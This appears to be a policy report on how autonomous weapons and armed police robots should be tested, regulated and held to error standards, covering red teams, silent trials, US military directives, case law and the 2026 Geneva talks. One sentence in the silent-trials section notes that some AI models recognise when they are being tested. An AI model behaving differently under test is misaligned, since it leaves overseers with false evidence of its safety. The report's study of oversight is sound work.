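Testers need a red team, a group that tries to make the machine fail. Useful results would include how long the team took to find each trick, what equipment it needed and whether the trick still worked from another angle. If the team finds nothing in a month, that shows only that the machine withstood that team for a month. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats, and recommends red-team attacks both before and after the weapon enters service.

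### Officers in the same scenes

A system's error rate is easier to judge when compared with that of trained people in the same scenes. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to determine whether a machine meets the standard expected of humans, because armed conflict is so varied. This is a fair objection to a general claim that a weapon is "as good as a soldier", but it has less force against a comparison limited to particular scenes, such as a man pulling an object from his jacket at night. The article also expects stricter standards for distinguishing targets in a city than in an uninhabited area, which is a reason to report results for each setting separately.

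Comparing a machine with police officers has to include misses as well as false alarms. Suppose officers shoot 10% of the people with phones and fail to shoot 10% of the people with guns, while a machine shoots only 2% of the people with phones but misses 30% of the people with guns. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, which means they distinguish guns from phones about equally well. The machine shoots one-fifth as many people with phones because its firing threshold is higher. If engineers lowered that threshold until the machine missed only 10% of the people with guns, it would shoot about 10% of the people with phones, like the officers. The fair method is to set the machine's threshold to match the officers' miss rate, then compare false alarms.

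The officers and the machine should also receive the same reports and see the scene from the same position. If the police could use a remotely piloted robot instead, the test should compare the machine with an operator who watches through the robot's camera from a safe room. That operator can wait without personal risk, and should make fewer mistakes than an officer standing in front of the suspect. If the machine does better than the officer but not the remote operator, the police have little reason to remove the operator.

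Officers and a machine can also make different errors at the same rate. For example, officers may shoot people with phones, while the machine may shoot people beside trees. A reviewer who knows the mistakes people usually make will be slow to catch the machine's, so testers should also measure how well the human and machine perform together.

Few ready-made human standards exist. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends them as a benchmark, but it cautions that relevant ones may not exist and says the tools for this method are still being developed. Officers may also hold fire more often in a test than on duty, as the Spokane officers possibly did, which would make the human standard stricter than real life.

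### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the unarmed machine works beside a human team and records what it would have done, but the team doesn't see its output. Investigators later compare its decisions with what happened.

In such a trial, the Kenwood alert would only have been logged. The trial also captures far more ordinary scenes than actors could stage. A camera at a station entrance that 10,000 people use each day would film 300,000 entries in a month, although many would be by the same commuters and so provide less evidence than entries by 300,000 different people. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which is another reason to collect evidence from ordinary use.

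The output has to stay hidden from officers because showing it would change the result. An officer who sees an alert may draw a gun, and the frightened person may then behave in a way that seems to confirm the alert. The organisers should still decide beforehand what to do if the machine detects a real gun. They could have a separate reviewer check each alert and tell the officers only if a weapon is confirmed.

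Silent trials measure false alarms much better than misses. Investigators can check every alert, but they can't search everyone the system didn't flag, so failing to flag someone with a hidden gun would count as a correct decision. Real attacks are also too rare to appear in most trials, so investigators have to use staged scenes to measure the miss rate.

Police could use the same method on recorded body-camera footage. If researchers labelled every encounter in which someone suddenly produced a harmless object, they could also calculate the human false-alarm rate, which is impossible from shooting records alone.

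### Updates and incidents

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. An update that improves recognition of rifles may worsen recognition of umbrellas, and compressing a model to fit on a drone can change its behaviour. The Department of Defense manual therefore tells testers to consider the effects of compression. It also requires them to support monitoring of weapons in service, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

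Repeating 3,000 staged scenes would take one crew more than six weeks, so if a supplier updated its software every month, a new version would always arrive before the testers finished. Testers can check an update more quickly by running the old and new versions on every recorded scene and examining the scenes where they disagree. Scenes where the new version would fire and the old one did not deserve the most attention. Testers also need to add new secret scenes, because developers gradually learn the old ones from the test results.

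Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests must undergo appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new review by senior officials, unless the weapon belongs to an exempt category. But testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon. Rapid changes are useful when an enemy finds a new trick or the weapon shows a dangerous fault, though they leave the least time to find out what else has changed.

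Some faults will appear only in service because, according to the guidebook, many failures with grave consequences are very rare. Operators should therefore report near misses as well as deaths. If human reviewers stop 99 of every 100 wrongful requests to fire, there will be about 99 near misses for each wrongful shot, and investigators could find the fault before anyone dies. Each report should include the software version, the images, the stated probability and any earlier warning. Someone also has to count the people the machine assessed correctly, or the reports will lack a denominator, as police records do.

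The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation in June 2026 that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets.

### What American military rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including against opponents who adapt. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the attack or seek its operator's input. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's senior reviews when military need is urgent.

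The current directive replaces the earlier version's "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which the think tank CNAS (2023) calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, because no finite test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. However, the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, or what error rate the confidence refers to. It requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no numbers itself.

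The manual is more specific about methods, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. This excludes the language models and vision-language models described earlier.

The manual's example measures, which include accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of threats detected), also need careful use in systems near lethal force. Precision depends on how common threats are, so it would be far higher in a test where half of the objects are guns than on a street, where few are. The manual lets each programme add its own measures, and the false-alarm rate should be among them.

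These documents describe how to test, but outsiders can see less and less of the results. The Pentagon ended its public weapons-testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon said that cuts to its independent testing office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. The watchdog group POGO has archived the office's earlier annual reports, which had become much harder to find.

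Testers are also in short supply. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make the office responsible for checking autonomous weapons. A watchdog found that staff cuts have led to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). A separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

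The military has good reason to keep some results secret, but not all of them. A list of scenes that fool a weapon would help an enemy. The Pentagon could still publish the number of independent trials, the false alarms and misses in each broad setting, and the share of cases the weapon decided, without revealing which shirt or label defeats it.

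## What the law requires and how strict a standard should be

A careful test can show that a machine wrongly fires in fewer than one harmless scene in 1,000, but no law states whether that is good enough. Lawmakers wrote the rules on force for human shooters, and a court applying them usually asks what the shooter believed and whether that belief was reasonable. If software made the decision, the court would first have to work out whose belief counts.

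### Officers who are wrong about a threat

The main international standard for police is the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in Havana in 1990. The principles do not bind governments, though courts often cite them. Under them, officers may fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few closely related cases, and only if milder means would not work. Officers may kill intentionally only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They should give a warning and leave time for the person to obey, unless that would put someone at undue risk.

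The principles do not settle what follows when the threat turns out not to exist, and countries differ. In English criminal law, an officer who honestly believed in the threat can claim self-defence even if the belief was unreasonable, though a jury may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. American constitutional law instead uses an objective test, set out by the Supreme Court in *Graham v. Connor* (1989).

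Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham's friend was driving, and officers handcuffed and injured Graham. In Graham v. Connor, the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for split-second decisions, so a reasonable mistake can still be lawful.

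American courts have declined to put a number on how sure an officer must be. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer may shoot a fleeing suspect only with probable cause to believe that the suspect is dangerous. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage. The law therefore sets a threshold for firing without giving engineers a number to use.

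In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously told courts to consider all the relevant events leading up to a police shooting. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls linked to his rental car. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and shot him dead. The lower courts looked only at the two seconds before the first shot, when Felix was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court rejected that approach but left open whether it counts against officers if they created the danger themselves.

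The European Court of Human Rights looks even further back, to how an operation was planned. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, who the soldiers believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car held no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) the court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The soldiers' superiors had presented guesses to them as facts, much as the dispatcher had to Taylor's officers.

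### What a reasonable officer's fear could mean for a machine

Under the *Graham* test, an officer's fear can matter for two reasons, neither of which applies easily to a robot. It can justify a shot, because the officer's life may really be in danger, and it can help excuse a mistake, because frightened people in a hurry misread what they see.

A robot that a suspect threatens to smash is property, and American law does not generally allow killing to protect property, though danger to bystanders and officers nearby still counts. Haste is also a weaker excuse, because even if the robot had only half a second to act, its engineers had months to choose the threshold and the police had weeks to decide where to put it. A court following *Barnes* would examine those decisions. But *Barnes* left open how to treat officers who helped create the danger, which matters a great deal here because whoever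 placed the robot may have caused the hurry, as with the sentry gun beside a door.

A court could instead ask whether a reasonable officer who saw the same picture would have fired. That test would excuse a robot on grounds meant for people. The Basic Principles support a stricter standard, since they call on governments to give officers shields, helmets and bulletproof vests so that they need their weapons less. A robot protects an officer better than any vest, so police who can stay behind one should have to wait longer before they fire.

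One part of the inquiry would be easier with a machine, because a log can show that the software put the probability of a gun at 85%, while nobody can check how afraid an officer was. If the system was well calibrated, about one in seven people given that score would have no gun, and the department would have to persuade a jury that it was reasonable to fire anyway.

Americans who sue over police force usually sue a person or a city, and a robot is neither. An officer who sent the robot could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was illegal. Hardly any earlier cases involve robots, so this defense would often succeed. Cities have no such immunity, but a plaintiff has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the injury. That is often hard when an officer makes a bad decision alone, but it should be easier with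 a machine, because a firing threshold that the police chief approved is plainly a policy.

A city might still defend itself by arguing that nobody intended a shot caused by a software fault. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limit on police seizures covers only people whom the government stops "through means intentionally applied". If judges accepted this defence, the worst malfunctions would be the hardest to sue over under the Constitution, and the victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

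### Doubt in war

The law of war has an explicit rule for cases of doubt. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the detailed rules protecting civilians, requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets the same presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, and it names schools as an example. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty. The US Defense Department long denied that any such presumption bound it, but in 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

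It is unclear how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom joined the treaty, it declared that the rule on persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The presumption plainly rules out a threshold near 0.5 in the firing formula, since a machine that fires at 51% fires in doubt. But one army could set the threshold at 0.8 and another at 0.99, and both could claim to obey Article 50, even though one in five people rated exactly 80% likely to be combatants would be a civilian.

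The presumption also has no effect when a system is confident but wrong. If an old database record labels a school as a barracks and the software assigns that label 99% confidence, the rule never applies. An overconfident system can therefore defeat the purpose of the presumption while appearing fully compliant in its log, which makes calibration a legal matter as well as a technical one. A weapon that treats everyone in an area as a target, as Kokhanovskyy described his drones, reverses the presumption.

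Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. States usually take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A robot that can wait or move closer without risking a soldier makes more checking feasible, so an army that has robots should have to check more under the same rule. If the reports about Minab are right, rechecking the record was feasible too, because officials had received an instruction from the software to do it.

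The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet once a weapon has lost contact with its operator, because only the weapon's own software can then detect that a child has walked into view. An army that sends a drone out of radio range has to give it some way to detect such a change and turn away, or use it only where civilians are very unlikely to appear.

Article 36 also requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. A lawyer can judge a new bullet largely from its design and the wounds it causes, but whether a neural network can tell soldiers from farmers depends on the terrain, the season and what the farmers carry. The review can be no better than the test data, and states rarely publish the reviews or the data. No treaty requires police forces to carry out these reviews.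 The Basic Principles ask governments to evaluate new weapons carefully, but only those meant to incapacitate without killing.

### American rules on armed machines

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy with the testing requirements described earlier, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exemptions include supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend against missiles and other objects, but a weapon that selects people as targets by itself needs the review.

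The directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon. Because it is department policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It does not apply to the police.

Rules for the police come from states and cities, and a city can quickly loosen or tighten its own. A 2021 California law requires police to get their local government's approval for military equipment, including robots, which is why San Francisco's supervisors had to vote on a policy in 2022. An early draft barred robots from using force against people. The police replaced that line with the permission for deadly force described earlier, and the supervisors added that only a few senior officers could authorise it. A week later, the supervisors reversed themselves, banned deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

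Attempts at statewide bans have had mixed results. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against weaponised robots in 2024. In 2026 the Massachusetts House passed another, H.5444, by 155 votes to 1. On 30 November Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots, which suggests the Massachusetts bill had not taken effect by then.

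But Guariglia's statement is too sweeping to prove it. North Dakota has barred police from putting lethal weapons on drones since 2015 but allows less-lethal weapons, and Illinois barred both in 2023. These laws cover only drones, so neither would have stopped police from using a ground robot like the one in Dallas.

### What the Geneva conference decided

International talks have focused on war. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, they agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

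The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier working draft from the expert group that ran the talks, describes autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. Its description covers a weapon even if a human set the target's parameters in advance, so the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would count if the investigators are right about it.

The draft would prohibit using such a weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Other uses would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Among the ways to achieve it, the draft lists:

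- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- a bar on significant changes that the system makes to its own mission parameters, including through learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time
The first of these resembles the design limits on place, time and target described earlier. Separately, the draft asks states to review later changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, and to reduce automation bias and bias in data sets. None of these measures comes with an error rate. A state could promise to reduce bias "as much as possible" and field a weapon that misidentifies one farmer in ten.

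The text became weaker before states agreed on it. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, removed a disputed paragraph in the last week, and Austria regretted losing the provisions on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations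 Growing* (2026) that the text understated the group's progress but was sufficient to begin negotiations.

States also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told the September meeting that each state should decide how to exercise control, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. One government could read the text as requiring a person to examine each target, while another could read it as allowing one operator to launch 50 drones with a set of instructions.

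The review conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with the text. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes two accounts of the result. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons as a significant step forward. A news report emphasised that diplomats had failed to agree on negotiating a binding ban, which the United States and others opposed.

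The states agreed to draft rules but not to make them binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Drafting may still be useful, because a detailed text could become national policy or the basis for a treaty among willing states outside the convention. But any protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The convention covers armed conflict, so a protocol would not apply to police robots or school drones.

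### Requiring a machine to match a trained human

The law sets no numerical standard, so people who write about these weapons have proposed several standards of their own. Requiring a machine to do as well as a trained human would change the law least, because courts already use a human benchmark in both war and policing. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant.

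Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, gives the best support for this position in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who is rational, compassionate and careful, whereas real soldiers are tired, angry and afraid, and see what they expect to see. The experiments on priming, fear and sleep loss support this. Heller also answers the claim that killing is acceptable only when the killer feels its moral weight, by pointing out that little modern combat involves a soldier looking an enemy in the eye.

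Heller's reply answers those who reject machines merely for being unlike people, but it does not establish that machines make fewer mistakes. Prior expectations can also bias how vision-language models interpret images, and the small language models that fit on a drone did badly on the law of war. Human weakness lowers the standard a machine must meet, but somebody still has to show that the machine meets it.

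The standard also depends on which human the machine replaces, as surrender illustrates. The law forbids attacking a person who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes that armies may use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender if the target has very little time to surrender between launch and impact. Nobody expects an artillery shell to detect a surrender. A weapon that searches for hours is different because its targets have plenty of time to surrender and it may meet them at close range.

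A weapon that ignores surrender is no worse than the crew of a distant gun, but it is far worse than an infantry patrol. A drone that hunts soldiers through a trench does the patrol's job, so its makers should have to meet the patrol's standard. Surrender is also hard to test, because soldiers surrender in many ways and an enemy may fake it to get close. A soldier deceived in that way may die, whereas losing a drone matters less to an army, which is a reason to design drones to err towards accepting surrender.

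Under this standard, the same people would answer for a machine's error as for a human's, and often nobody does. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about a target usually is not one. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike, for example. If courts treat an error as reasonable because the machine performs as well as a soldier, its victims will also lack redress. Human errors are excused partly out of sympathy for a frightened person, and that reason does not apply to the organisation that bought the machine.

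### Requiring a machine to do better than any human

Arkin's argument that a robot need not protect itself supports a stricter standard. A robot that can let a suspect fire first should do better than an officer who cannot. Robots and software also fail in a way that people do not.

Suppose 1,000 officers each meet a man with a folding umbrella on the same day, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of shooting him. On average one man dies, and five deaths would be very rare. Now suppose 1,000 robots running the same software meet those men instead, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the latest update makes the robots mistake every umbrella for a rifle. The average is still one death, but if the fault exists, the robots shoot all 1,000 men before anyone can switch them off. A regulator who wants to avoid that outcome has a good reason to demand a lower error rate from machines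 and to limit how many can run a new version at once.

The strongest objection to a stricter standard is that it could lead to more deaths before any machine meets it. If officers shoot 10% of the people who suddenly pull out a phone in a given kind of scene, and a robot that misses real threats equally often shoots 5%, then refusing the robot until it reaches 1% is hard to defend, because police would shoot 50 more people than the robot in every 1,000 such scenes.

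But the figures leave out the unarmed or remotely operated robots that police could use instead, which might shoot fewer than 5%. The machine should be compared with the best practical alternative, which will sometimes be a human in front of the suspect but more often will be something else. This standard is stricter than matching an officer, but it does not require perfection. It also depends on the setting. When a missile will reach a ship in 67 seconds, no human alternative may be much use, so a machine only needs to be better than the crew.

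People who want machines to meet a higher standard than humans tend to hold the manufacturer and the certifying official responsible when a weapon falls short, as regulators do when an aircraft part fails. American law makes that difficult for military equipment. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed known dangers.

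After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, families of people killed sued both the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. In 1996, after a case at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims as part of a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability. A stricter standard for manufacturers would therefore have little effect in war unless legislators also changed who can sue.

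### Judging people, rules and weapon together

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that reliability belongs to the whole system of people, rules and weapon. A rifle is neither reliable nor unreliable at sparing civilians until someone aims it under some set of orders. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for the error rate of an autonomous weapon by itself.

A simple calculation supports Wood's argument. Suppose that a machine wrongly asks to fire at 1% of harmless people, and a reviewer with a second camera stops 95% of those requests. The system then shoots one in 2,000 harmless people. If the reviewer sees only the picture that misled the machine and stops half of the requests, the system shoots one in 200, which is ten times as many with the same weapon.

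The cases described earlier fit this view better than any other. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers judged the alert correctly, but the messaging around them failed. A standard that covered only the software or only the reviewers would miss that failure. The European court reasoned similarly about Gibraltar when it accepted the soldiers' belief but condemned the operation.

Wood's view is weak because it lets everyone shift responsibility to someone else. A supplier can defend a poor detector by saying that a human checks every alert, while the human reviewer assumes that the detector is good. An army also cannot test the whole system until it has chosen the crew, the orders and the place, all of which may change within a week. Evaluators therefore need separate figures for the weapon as well as one for the whole system, even if only the whole system's performance determines how many people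 die.

Under this approach, the organisation that put the parts together is responsible. A British police case provides a precedent. In 2005 officers in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes because they believed he was a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under health and safety law of failing to protect the public, and the judge fined it £175,000. Such a prosecution does not depend on what any officer or machine believed. But one public body pays the fine to another, so no individual is punished.

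Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon really makes its own choices, nobody can fairly be blamed for a choice that neither the programmer nor the commander could foresee, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. The expert group's draft simply declares that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

Wood's approach offers a way to put that into practice. A commander cannot foresee which person a weapon will wrongly kill, but can know that it wrongly fires at one farmer in 500, and is responsible for accepting that risk. If nobody has measured the rate, the commander is responsible for using the weapon without knowing it. This works only if a named official has to accept the whole system's error rate in writing before the weapon is used. Otherwise, no one will again be responsible for the unforeseeable error.

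### Prohibiting machines that target people

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits on their targets, area, duration, situations and scale. The proposal would allow a missile defence aimed only at missiles but prohibit drones that kill every person they see.

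A ban on targeting people is attractive in practice because it avoids the judgements that machines make worst. Machines can recognise a tank by its appearance, but they need context to judge whether someone is a civilian, is taking part in the fighting or is trying to surrender. An inspector would also find it easier to check whether software contains a category for people than whether it recognises surrender 99% of the time.

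The line still leaves gaps. A drone that attacks a tank will kill the crew, and a ban on targeting humans would not by itself have covered the drone sent against the propane tank in Zaporizhzhia. Only the ICRC's second set of rules, on where and in what situations such weapons may operate, would have protected the people nearby. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons also needs a numerical threshold, since every weapon is unpredictable to some degree. The ICRC is particularly worried about AI that can respond differently to the same input, but software that always responds the same way can be just as surprising when it first processes an unfamiliar object, such as an umbrella.

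Heller's reply applies here too. If a machine that targets soldiers would kill fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises of precision, but it compares whole wars rather than the weapons used in them. The better argument for a ban is that nobody has yet published evidence that a machine can make these judgements reliably in a real war, and states will be reluctant to give up such weapons once thousands are in use.

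Past weapons bans give only partial reason to expect a ban on autonomous weapons to hold. The ICRC points to the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread, and to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. But blinding lasers were never central to any army's plans. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, recently left the landmine treaty because they feared invasion. Autonomous drones matter more to armies than blinding lasers or landmines, and the states using them in Ukraine have the strongest reasons to refuse a ban.

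The case for prohibiting machines from deciding to fire is much stronger for the police. Officers can often wait, most of the people they meet are harmless, and a human can operate the robot remotely, so a police force would gain little from letting software make the decision. EFF wants to go further and prohibit weaponised police drones and robots generally, including those that a human controls. That would have ruled out the killing in Dallas, where a human made the decision.

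The wider ban has a drawback, because the remote operator of an armed robot could sometimes hold fire where an officer in danger would shoot. Supporters can reply that police would also use the robot in situations where they now use no force. London officers, for example, used force more often when they carried Tasers. Nobody has run a trial to compare the two effects. Until someone does, a legislature could ban lethal weapons on police robots and allow less-lethal ones as an experiment with published results.

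Responsibility is easiest to assign when a weapon is banned. Anyone who deploys it has broken the law, even if it never fires, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that any mistake it made was unreasonable. But if a permitted weapon kills the wrong people, as when a missile defence system shoots down an airliner, a court still has to decide who accepted the risk and whether they should have.
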